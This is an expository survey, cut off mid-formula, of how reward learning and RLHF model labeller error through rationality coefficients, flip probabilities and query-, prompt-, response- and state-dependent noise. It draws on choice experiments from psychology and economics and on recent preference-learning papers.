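# Query-dependent rationality coefficients and label noise in reward learning

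## How reward learning models human error

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person values from the person's choices. They produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person values more. Engineers use these methods when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. They train a robot, a game-playing program or a language model to score well on the inferred function. But people sometimes choose against their own values because they misread a question, get tired, or fail to tell two similar options apart. A reward learning method therefore needs a model of how often this happens, and that model determines how strongly a single answer affects the inferred reward function.

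The usual model of human error in reward learning uses one noise level for all questions, while query-dependent models let the noise level vary with the question.

### From choices to a reward function

A query is a question a researcher asks a person, usually a choice between two options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of a clip so that the clips' total rewards predicted the contractors' answers. Meanwhile, a second network learned to take actions that earned the predicted reward. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip,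 for which the researchers had no obvious reward formula.

Going from rewards to predicted answers takes a choice rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that one rule covers most kinds of human feedback, from comparisons to switching a robot off. This is the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann-rational model, under which the probability of choosing option c from a set C grows exponentially with its reward r(c):

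$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) leaves

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\Delta)} = \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(A) - r(B)$$

Here Δ is the reward gap and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Statisticians call the two-option form the Bradley–Terry model. The Elo rating system in chess uses a related formula to predict the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

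The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β approaches infinity, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1, and each answer becomes a hard constraint on the reward function. The inverse, 1/β, is called the temperature or noise scale. Some papers use β for this inverse, so it helps to check which convention a formula follows.

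*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the classic derivation of the softmax rule. It assumes that a person perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the softmax rule exactly. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the maximum-entropy, or least committal, distribution for a chooser whose expected reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount. Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way. Much of the rule's appeal is practical, since its closed form and gradient are both simple.

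Fitting proceeds by maximum likelihood: find the reward function under which the recorded answers were most probable. In practice this means minimising

$$L(r) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)]\big)$$

over all comparisons, a comparison being a query together with its answer. If people choose A over B in 75 cases out of 100, and nothing else constrains the two rewards, the best fit is βΔ = ln 3, or about 1.1. If they choose A every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the data a little more probable. Mistakes are therefore useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, make the point with two teachers who compare nearly equal options. The perfect teacher's answers reveal only which option is better, while the teacher who sometimes slips also reveals that the gap is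 small.

The likelihood contains β and Δ only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no prediction. Most researchers therefore fix β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work typically left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose a constant, often by rule of thumb. Experiments with simulated people also need a value for β. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for instance, tuned β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward.

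### What a single coefficient permits

Even with a single global coefficient β, the error rate varies between queries because it also depends on how much the options differ in value. At β = 1, a person picks the better of two options 55% of the time when their values differ by 0.2, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. If labellers disagree more about some queries than others, that alone is no reason to abandon the global coefficient, because the options in those queries may be closer in value.

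A single global rationality coefficient β cannot fit two queries that have the same reward gap but different error rates. Suppose one query offers two short replies to a greeting, another offers two long technical explanations, and the reward gap between the options is 1 in both. If β is 2 for the greeting and 0.5 for the explanations, people choose the better option 88% of the time for the greeting and 62% of the time for the explanations.

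A model that assumes β = 1 everywhere can fit those answers only by adjusting the reward. If the reward is unconstrained, the model will infer a gap of 2 for the greeting and 0.5 for the explanations. The true gaps are equal, so this fourfold difference comes entirely from the difference in noise.

Noise is homoscedastic when its size is the same for every observation and heteroscedastic when it differs. In the derivation from random disturbances, the disturbance to the perceived gap has a standard deviation of about 1.8/β in reward units. With a global β, this standard deviation is constant, so the noise is homoscedastic, even though the error rate varies with the gap. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.9 for the greeting and 3.6 for the explanations, so the noise is heteroscedastic.

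Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 2. Under β = 1, this mistake has a 12% probability, so it has little effect on the fitted reward function. Under β = 3, the probability is about 1 in 400, so fitting distorts the reward function to make the choice more likely. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulated grid worlds, a default of β = 1 did badly when the simulated person was very noisy, while a β fitted to calibration answers came close to the true value. They advise guessing low when β is uncertain.

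The human evidence behind that advice is thin. The user study had seven participants, who answered comparisons almost perfectly, so fitting β to their comparisons made little difference. The gain came from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made awkward to give. Still, if β does vary between queries, the mathematics suggests that a compromise global value would be too high for the hard queries and too low for the easy ones, and that the model would take mistakes on the hard queries for preferences.

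### What the coefficient could depend on

A researcher who gives up the global coefficient has to decide what β varies with. It can vary by person. Barnett and colleagues give each teacher a separate β, which they assume the learning system is given in advance, and use it to decide whom to ask next. Asking the less rational teacher is often better, for the reason given above. β can also vary by type of feedback. Steering a robot through a task by hand is harder than saying which of two recorded attempts looked better, so Jeon and colleagues allow each feedback signal its own coefficient, and Ghosal and colleagues estimate one for each type.

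The rationality coefficient can also depend on the query itself. The same person, giving the same type of feedback, may answer some queries reliably and others barely better than chance, even when the reward gap Δ is equal. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) write the coefficient as a function of the two options being compared, with a different function for each teacher. For a single teacher, or a pool of labellers treated as one, that function is the query-dependent coefficient β(q), and the choice rule becomes σ(β(q)Δ).

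### Flipped labels

Noise can also be modeled separately from the temperature. Under the softmax rule, the probability of error falls quickly as the reward gap grows. At β = 1 and a gap of 10, a person would choose wrongly about once in 22,000 queries, but people make mistakes more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that human raters have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero even when the difference is extreme. They list this among several adjustments that early experiments had shown to be helpful.

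Half of all random answers come out right by luck, so a 10% chance of a random answer equals a 5% chance of reversing the label that the choice rule produced. That chance is the flip probability, ε. With flips included, the probability that the recorded label favours A is

$$P(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

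and at ε = 0.05 it can never rise above 95% or fall below 5%.

The two kinds of noise have different shapes, as the chance of a correct label at several gaps makes plain:

| Reward gap | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 55% | 52% | 54% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 94% |

When the rationality coefficient β is lower, people need a larger reward gap between two options to reach the same accuracy, but they can still reach it if the gap is large enough. A fixed probability of flipping the label barely affects accuracy when the options are close, because accuracy is already near 50%, but it caps accuracy when one option is clearly better. Roughly, a low β describes a person who cannot see the difference well, while a flip probability describes a person who sees it but sometimes records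 the wrong answer.

The difference also affects training. Suppose the current reward function puts the rejected option 10 points ahead of the chosen one. Without flips, at β = 1, that comparison adds about 10 to the loss, and its gradient with respect to the reward difference is nearly as large as a single comparison can produce. With ε = 0.05, it adds only about 3, and the gradient is less than a thousandth as large. The fit in effect ignores the label as an accident, which is useful if it was one but removes a needed correction if the reward function was wrong.

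A model can include both a rationality coefficient β and a flip probability ε. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has simulated teachers with both, so researchers can vary each separately. Both *B-Pref* and the 2017 work assume that ε is the same for every query, just as a global β assumes constant rationality. Later methods let ε depend on the query, as can also be done with β.

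### Reward models and DPO in language-model training

Language-model developers use the same choice rule. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then have it write two answers to each prompt, ask labellers which is better, and train a reward model on the labellers' choices. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss without a coefficient, which is equivalent to a global β of 1. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from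 the first phase. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards unusual text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes the separate reward model. It starts from a known fact about the last phase: for any reward function r, the best possible language model π satisfies an exact formula, in which each answer's probability equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by an exponential function of its reward and rescaled. Solving that formula for the reward of answer y to prompt x gives

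$$r(x,y) = \beta_{\text{DPO}} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta_{\text{DPO}} \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling term, which would be very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Developers can minimise it directly on the labelled pairs, much as in ordinary supervised learning, and the language model doubles as its own reward model.

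Papers on DPO write its penalty coefficient simply as β, so readers may mistake it for the rationality coefficient. The penalty coefficient, $\beta_{\text{DPO}}$, sets how strongly training ties the language model to the reference model. Developers choose it, and it is not an estimate of how often labellers err. The rationality coefficient is a separate quantity, which the original DPO loss implicitly fixes at 1. The two are easy to confuse because, with a rationality coefficient b put back in, the loss depends only on the product b·$\beta_{\text{DPO}}$. Doubling the assumed reliability of the labellers therefore has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty coefficient.

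## Evidence that error rates depend on the question

To test whether the rationality coefficient β varies between queries, a researcher must compare people's error rates on queries with the same reward gap. Ordinary preference data don't allow this comparison because nobody knows the true rewards. Psychologists and economists instead set tasks that have a right answer, or adjust the options until a person values them equally.

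### Tasks with a right answer

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes the simplest case, an experiment from 1969. Tversky and Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area, so the gap in area was the same whichever of the two it was paired with. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, and 67% of the time when the shapes were less alike. Under the softmax rule, 85% accuracy means that βΔ is about 1.7, and 67% means about 0.7, so β has to be nearly two and a half times as high for the similar pair.

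A model with a single global β cannot fit these answers, whatever rewards it assigns. When the inmates compared the two equal rectangles with each other, they chose each one half the time, so the model must give both the same reward. It must then predict the same accuracy when each is compared with the larger rectangle. In the earlier example of greetings and explanations, the rewards could account for a difference in noise because the two queries had no options in common.

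Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, ran a much larger test. They wrote 2,220 problems, most of them a choice between two lotteries, and gave 50 to each of 1,148 online participants. Participants had to say which lottery would have the highest average payout if a computer ran it many times, and a right answer could earn them $10. The right answer doesn't depend on how someone feels about risk, so a wrong answer is a mistake. On the average problem, 27% of the answers were wrong. Across the middle half of the problems, the error rate ranged from 14% to 38%.

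Enke and Shubatt then estimated how each feature of a problem shifts its error rate, holding constant the other features and the difference in average payout. Errors were about 7 percentage points more common when neither lottery dominated the other (each was better in some respect), and about 15 points more common when both lotteries involved compound probabilities (a chance of a chance). More possible outcomes, larger payouts and the presence of losses also raised the error rate.

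The most important feature was one that Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity. To compute it, line up each lottery's outcomes from worst to best, take the average absolute difference between the two lotteries at matching ranks, and subtract the difference in average payout. Three lotteries from Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, make a good example:

| Lottery | Payout | Average | Excess dissimilarity to C |
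|---|---|---|---|
| A | $27 with probability 25%, otherwise $3 | $9.00 | $0.30 |
| B | $9 for sure | $9.00 | $4.40 |
| C | $20 with probability 20%, otherwise $3.20 | $6.56 | – |

A and B each pay $2.44 more than C on average. But A has nearly the same distribution of payoffs as C, with a slightly better chance of a larger prize, while choosing between B and C means weighing a safe $9 against a small chance of $20. A model with a global coefficient would treat the two comparisons as equally hard.

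The features and the payout difference together explained 31% of the variation in error rates. Some of the rest is sampling noise, since a typical problem had only 22 answers. A larger concern is that the task resembles mental arithmetic more than a judgment of taste. Enke and Shubatt assume that whatever makes a lottery's average payout hard to work out also makes it hard to judge how much one would like the lottery. In support, they found that people choosing lotteries for themselves felt less certain about problems that scored as complex on their index.

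### Why similar options are easy to compare

In an old example, which He and Natenzon trace to L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for minor improvements such as a bell. The child still cannot decide between the better bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the better bicycle over the first one.

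The bell adds little value, so a model with a global coefficient predicts that the child will choose between the bicycles almost at random. In fact the choice is easy, because the bicycles are otherwise identical. Suppose that the child misjudges each option's value by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, that the plain bicycle and the pony are worth the same, and that the bell adds 0.2. If the errors for the bicycle and the pony are independent, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony only 56% of the time. But a child who overrates one bicycle will overrate the other too. If those two errors have a correlation of 0.99, they almost cancel, the standard deviation of the error in the difference shrinks to 0.14, and the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 92% of the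 time.

He and Natenzon study a general version of this idea, the moderate utility model, which Halff proposed in 1976. The probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = F\left(\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

where u is the value of an option, F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d is a measure of how different the two options are. If F is the logistic function, this is the softmax rule with a query-dependent coefficient β(q) = 1/d(A,B). The coefficient is not free to take any value for any pair, because d has to be a distance in the mathematical sense. It is the same in both directions, and going from A to C directly can never be longer than going by way of B.

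Researchers can test this restriction without knowing anyone's values. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. With a global coefficient, the gap between A and C is the sum of two positive gaps, so people must choose A over C more than 80% of the time. This is an instance of strong transitivity. Moderate transitivity requires only more than 60%, the lower of the two figures. (If the two figures are equal, the third may equal them.) He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities over a finite set of options fit the moderate utility formula if and only if they are moderately transitive.

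Choices between the rectangles violate strong transitivity, and so do choices between lotteries in a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon also report. The experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then added a third lottery that dominated the safer one. Students chose the third lottery 95% of the time over the safer lottery but only 78% of the time over the risky one, although its advantage should have been about the same over both. Differences in risk appetite between students probably don't explain this gap, because the experimenters tuned the lotteries to each student. Moderate transitivity holds in both experiments, though a review that He and Natenzon quote found a few exceptions to it, along with frequent violations of strong transitivity.

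He and Natenzon leave the distance open, so anyone who wants to predict errors has to choose one. For options with several attributes, Shubatt and Yang add up the differences attribute by attribute, ignoring their signs. The ease of a comparison then depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k (x_k - y_k)\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k (x_k - y_k)\right|}$$

where x and y are the two options and w_k is the weight of attribute k. The top is the reward gap, after advantages and disadvantages have offset each other, and the bottom is the total before they do. If one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on one, nothing offsets anything, and the ratio is 1 however small the gap.

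Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan X′ costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan Y costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For a household that uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, X and X′ both cost about $50.16, which is $11.30 less than Y. Compared with Y, X has a monthly fee that is 5 cents higher and data charges that are $11.35 lower, so the ratio is 11.30/11.40, or 0.99. X′ has a fee that is $21.05 higher than Y's and data charges that are $32.35 lower, so the ratio is 11.30/53.40, or 0.21.

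Shubatt and Yang convert the ratio into a probability of choosing correctly, using a curve that runs from 50% at a ratio of 0 to 1 − κ at a ratio of 1. Here κ is the chance of a slip on even the most obvious choice, so it plays much the same role as a constant flip probability ε. With the settings from their simulations, which include no slips, the household would choose correctly 95% of the time between X and Y and 56% of the time between X′ and Y.

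They also tested the ratio on real choices. In an experiment on goods with several attributes, in which the experimenters set each option's value, the error rate was more than four times as high for the lowest ratios as for the highest. So was the rate at which people contradicted themselves when they saw the same problem again. These differences overstate the effect of distance, because the reward gap is the ratio's numerator and low ratios therefore include many pairs of nearly equal value. More importantly, their model predicted choices between lotteries and between delayed payments 10–22% better than the leading models in those fields. Economists had already allowed the noise in risky choices to vary from one problem to the next (Hey 1995; Buschena and Zilberman 2000).

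### Purchases and surveys

Researchers who ask people about parks, transport or groceries cannot set the right answer, but they still need to know how complexity affects the consistency of people's choices. *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) studies this effect. *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1999) looks for it in ten datasets. Four recorded actual choices, such as yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work, and six came from surveys about hypothetical options.

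Swait and Adamowicz let the coefficient depend on the entropy H of each choice set:

$$\beta = \exp(\theta_1 H + \theta_2 H^2), \qquad H = -\sum_i Q_i \ln Q_i$$

Here Q_i is the probability the softmax rule gives option i with no adjustment for complexity. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all are equally likely. In eight of the ten datasets, this model fitted significantly better than one with a global coefficient. In four of those eight, the noise rose and then fell as entropy increased, and in the other four it only fell. One explanation Swait and Adamowicz offer is that people try harder when a choice looks difficult.

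This is weaker evidence than the number of datasets suggests. With two options, entropy depends only on the reward gap, and with more options, only on how their values compare. The test can therefore show that accuracy does not follow the softmax curve as the gap changes, but it cannot show that two queries with the same gap have different error rates. Swait and Adamowicz also assume that everyone has the same tastes, and concede that some of what looks like noise may be differences in taste.

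Complexity may also change how people decide, as well as how accurately they do it. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, model shoppers who switch between decision strategies as the task becomes more complex. Similarly, someone comparing two long documents might give up on the content and judge by the headings. No value of β describes that behaviour well, because the answers may be perfectly consistent and still be weak evidence of which document that person would prefer after reading both.

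### Disagreement between labellers

For language models, the evidence is mostly disagreement between labellers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, list four datasets with several judgments per comparison (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) in which a substantial fraction of comparisons received split votes. Developers usually keep only the majority label. They can instead train on the vote shares, but if they use the same rationality coefficient for every question, a close vote always produces a small estimated reward gap, even if the true gap is large and the labellers failed to see it.

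Labellers may split on a language-model prompt without any of them making a mistake, which is the main objection to treating split votes as the counterpart of the rectangle experiment and giving contested prompts a lower β. The labellers may want different things, or the prompt may leave the task open. If a user asks for a summary without specifying a length, one labeller may reward a three-sentence answer and another a three-paragraph answer, and both are right about the task as they understood it.

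Both possibilities come up in citations of *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. Fang and colleagues cite it among work showing that annotators with different backgrounds often prefer different answers to the same prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) cite it in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* to support the claim that the certainty of a judgment depends on the prompt, and they give unclear task specification as an example. They learn a noise scale for each prompt, which they acknowledge could reflect uncertain labellers, a difficult or unclear task, or errors in the models they used to estimate it.

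Discounting the answers to a query makes sense if they are noisy. But if they express the firm and opposed preferences of two groups, the method is discounting good data about what people want, and the resulting reward function may satisfy neither group.

### What repeated answers can settle

Suppose 100 people each answer a query once, and 70 choose A. Everyone might prefer A but have a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, or 70 people might firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, with nobody making mistakes. He and Natenzon point out that economists who study demand usually read such a figure in the second way, as a share of the population, while psychologists read it as variability within one person. With only one answer from each person, the data cannot distinguish between these readings, however many people are asked.

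Asking the same people again does help. If everyone has a 30% chance of error and answers afresh each time, a person's two answers will differ 42% of the time. If everyone has a firm preference, they will never differ. In general, let p_i be the probability that person i chooses A, and let p̄ be the average of p_i over all the people. Then

$$\underbrace{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{two people disagree}} \;-\; \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{one person's two answers differ}} \;=\; 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

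The first term can be estimated from one answer per person, but the second requires at least two from the same person. The difference between the two terms measures how much the probability of choosing A varies from person to person. Fang and colleagues train on the share of annotators who chose each response, with one vote per annotator, so their labels can be used to estimate only the first term.

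Large datasets with repeated answers exist for lotteries. Enke and Shubatt reanalysed about 975,000 decisions on 10,423 problems, in which workers chose the lottery they preferred and faced each problem five times. They scored every problem with a complexity index built from the right-answer task. The index correlated at 0.56 with the rate at which people contradicted themselves, and that rate rose by more than 33 percentage points from the least to the most complex problems. Differences in values between people cannot produce this pattern, because each person's choices are compared with their own choices a little earlier.

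Closeness in value does not account for much of it either. The difference in average payout is only a small component of the index. Enke and Shubatt also compared the index with a direct measure of closeness taken from prospect theory, a standard model of how people weigh gains, losses and odds. The index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation across problems as closeness did, depending on the measure of error.

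The same work shows how uneven noise can look like a preference. People who care only about average payout should choose a lottery over a guaranteed sum smaller than the lottery's average. But a lottery with widely spread payouts is harder to evaluate, so they choose more randomly and take it less often, which looks like a dislike of risk. If the guaranteed sum is larger than the lottery's average, the same randomness makes them take the lottery too often, which looks like a love of risk. These errors cancel out only if the researcher happens to have balanced the two kinds of problem.

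Repeating a question reveals only inconsistent mistakes. A labeller who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will give the same wrong answer every time. A labeller who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. If a labeller interprets an unclear request for a summary the same way both times, their disagreement with other labellers will look like a difference in values. If they interpret it differently the second time, the disagreement between their own answers will look like noise, even though each answer was correct for the task they had in mind.

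## Making the temperature a function of the query

A researcher who lets β vary needs a formula for β(q), because most datasets have only one or a few answers per query, which is rarely enough to estimate a separate coefficient for each. The formula must let answers to one query help estimate β for others, which rules out some patterns of error.

### Coefficients from features of the query

A simple choice is the log-linear form:

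$$\beta(q) = \exp(w \cdot z(q))$$

Here z(q) is a list of numerical features of the query, such as the length of the answers, and w holds one weight for each feature. The exponential keeps β positive and makes the effects of the features multiply. For example, if one feature is the number of words a labeller has to read, in thousands, and its weight is −0.69, each extra thousand words halves β. If all the weights are zero, β is 1 for every query and the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry. Swait and Adamowicz fitted an entropy model of this form to purchases and surveys.

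The log-linear form treats two queries with the same features as equally hard. It also can't represent interactions between features unless the researcher adds a feature for the combination. If long answers halve β and a technical subject also halves it, long technical answers must have a quarter of the original β. Replacing w·z(q) with a neural network of z(q) allows interactions, but still treats queries with the same features as equally hard.

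A cruder option is to sort queries into categories and give each category its own constant. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a separate coefficient for each teacher in each category and treats all the coefficients as known in advance.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a linear form instead:

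$$\beta(c) = \psi_0(c) + \gamma \cdot \psi(c)$$

The context c can be anything that affects reliability. For language models, the suggested examples are the labeller's age or gender, but the same mathematics applies to features of the query. The weights γ are unknown, while ψ₀ is a known function with no weight to estimate. Without ψ₀, β could not be distinguished from the reward.

The linear form makes fitting easier. The loss is convex in either the reward parameters or γ when the other is fixed, so any local minimum is then a global one. Liu and colleagues alternate between gradient steps on the two sets of parameters. They prove that this converges to the true parameters, up to sampling error, if the starting values are close enough and the two sets interact weakly.

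The log-linear form loses half of that convexity, because the loss is no longer convex in w when the reward function is held fixed. If the current reward function already ranks the chosen option higher, the loss on that comparison falls from ln 2 towards 0 as w·z(q) goes from very negative to very positive. This curve levels off at both ends, so it cannot be convex. The drawback of the linear form is that it allows β to be zero or negative.

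Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep β between 0 and 1 with a logistic function:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the answer, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. D depends on both the query and the option the labeller chose. If a question tends to elicit a well-known fallacy and the labeller avoids it, β stays high for that answer. A coefficient that depended only on the query would discount that answer along with the fallacious ones.

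Strictly speaking, a coefficient that depends on the labeller's answer is no longer a β(q), and the formula no longer describes how people choose. Suppose β is 0.9 if the labeller picks A and 0.1 if they pick B, and A is better by 2. The formula then gives A a probability of 86% and B a probability of 45%, which add up to 131% rather than 100%. It can still serve as a training loss, but nobody could use it to simulate a labeller.

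### One noise scale for each prompt

In language-model data, a query consists of a prompt and two responses, and the simplest place to put the noise is in the prompt. Khorasani and colleagues derive such a model from the random disturbances that also produce the softmax rule. A person perceives the value of response y to prompt x as

$$U(x,y) = r(x,y) + s(x)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is standard Gumbel noise, drawn independently for each response, and s(x) is a positive scale that depends on the prompt. Dividing both perceived values by s(x) doesn't change which one is larger, and the difference between two independent standard Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution. So

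$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s(x)}\right)$$

This is the heteroscedastic Bradley–Terry model, with β(q) = 1/s(x). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in a similar way, as the special case where the logistic noise has scale 1.

For a variant of DPO, Khorasani and colleagues estimate s(x) with a small neural network. Its inputs are a compressed embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that represents the text in a language model) and labels such as the prompt's subject area. They restrict the output to between ½ and 2, force its geometric mean over the training prompts to equal 1, and penalise the square of log s(x), so halving the scale is penalised as much as doubling it. The most reliable prompt's coefficient can therefore be at most four times the least reliable one's. This range is cautious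 but wide enough for the rectangle experiment, where β differed by a factor of about two and a half.

The model would fail on the rectangle experiment for a different reason. "Which rectangle is larger?" is a single prompt with three possible responses. Every pair of responses shares one scale, so within that prompt the model is just Bradley–Terry with a global coefficient, which cannot fit the inmates' answers. The same problem would arise with two nearly identical responses and a third in a completely different style. A scale per prompt can account for essay questions being harder to judge than arithmetic, but not for some pairs of essays being harder to compare than others.

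### One variance for each response

The Gaussian reward model puts the noise in the responses. It goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. Each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s of its own, and a person's impression of it follows a normal distribution with that mean and that standard deviation. When the impressions of two responses are independent, their variances add:

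$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Normal distributions are convenient here because the difference between two of them is normal even if their variances differ. Gumbel distributions with unequal scales have no such simple rule. Using the conversion from earlier, the equivalent rationality coefficient is roughly 1.8 divided by the square root.

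Suppose two responses differ in mean reward by 1. If both have a standard deviation of 1, people pick the better one 76% of the time. If one of them is confusing and has a standard deviation of 3, accuracy drops to 62%. Making the other equally confusing lowers it only to 59%.

Fang and colleagues build the model from a language model with two outputs, one for the mean and one for the variance. They pass the variance output through the softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), which is always positive. In their proofs, they instead model the logarithm of the standard deviation, which can take any real value. As with the other forms, choices alone do not determine the scale.

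The square root satisfies the triangle inequality, so the Gaussian model is a special case of the moderate utility model. It can fit the rectangles by giving a larger variance to the one that people found harder to compare with the largest. But it cannot fit every case in which similarity makes a choice easy, because it assumes independent errors. If the child choosing between bicycles and a pony is also offered a second pony with a ribbon, comparing the two bicycles or the two ponies is easy, but comparing a bicycle with a pony is hard. In the Gaussian model, if the bicycles share one variance and the ponies share another, the noise variance for a bicycle against a pony is the average of the noise variances for the two easy comparisons, so it cannot exceed both. Modeling this effect of similarity requires correlated errors or a feature of the pair, such as the dissimilarity measures that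 economists use for lotteries.

### One coefficient for each state

People can also teach a system by demonstrating a task, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what they did. At each step, the demonstrator chooses among actions in some situation, called a state. A person might drive well on an open road and badly in a car park, so it is natural to let reliability depend on the state.

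Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did this without a temperature. They describe each state by the skills it calls for and each demonstrator by the skills they have, and combine the two into an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1. The demonstrator then follows the best policy with probability ρ and picks an action at random otherwise:

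$$P(a \mid s) = \rho\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

where π* is the best policy and |A| is the number of actions. This resembles a flip probability more than a low β, because a demonstrator with ρ = 0.5 makes disastrous mistakes as readily as trivial ones. (For continuous actions, they widen the spread of the actions instead.)

The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, but few of those wins are evidence for state dependence. In three of the four experiments, including those with people operating robots and playing chess, letting expertise vary by state did not improve performance, so Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single expertise level. State dependence helped only in the fourth, a simulation with three unrelated tasks and three artificial demonstrators, each an expert at one task. When the demonstrators acted almost at random on the other two tasks,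 the learned policy scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When they acted correctly half the time on those tasks, the learned policy scored 0.86, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.90.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, puts the state dependence in β itself. He gives each state s a list of features φ(s), and writes both its cost and its coefficient as weighted sums of those features, with weights θ_R and θ_β. A trajectory ξ, the sequence of states a person passes through, then has probability

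$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, \theta_R^\top \phi(s)\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(-\theta_\beta^\top\, \Phi_\xi\, \theta_R\big), \qquad \Phi_\xi = \sum_{s \in \xi}\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$$

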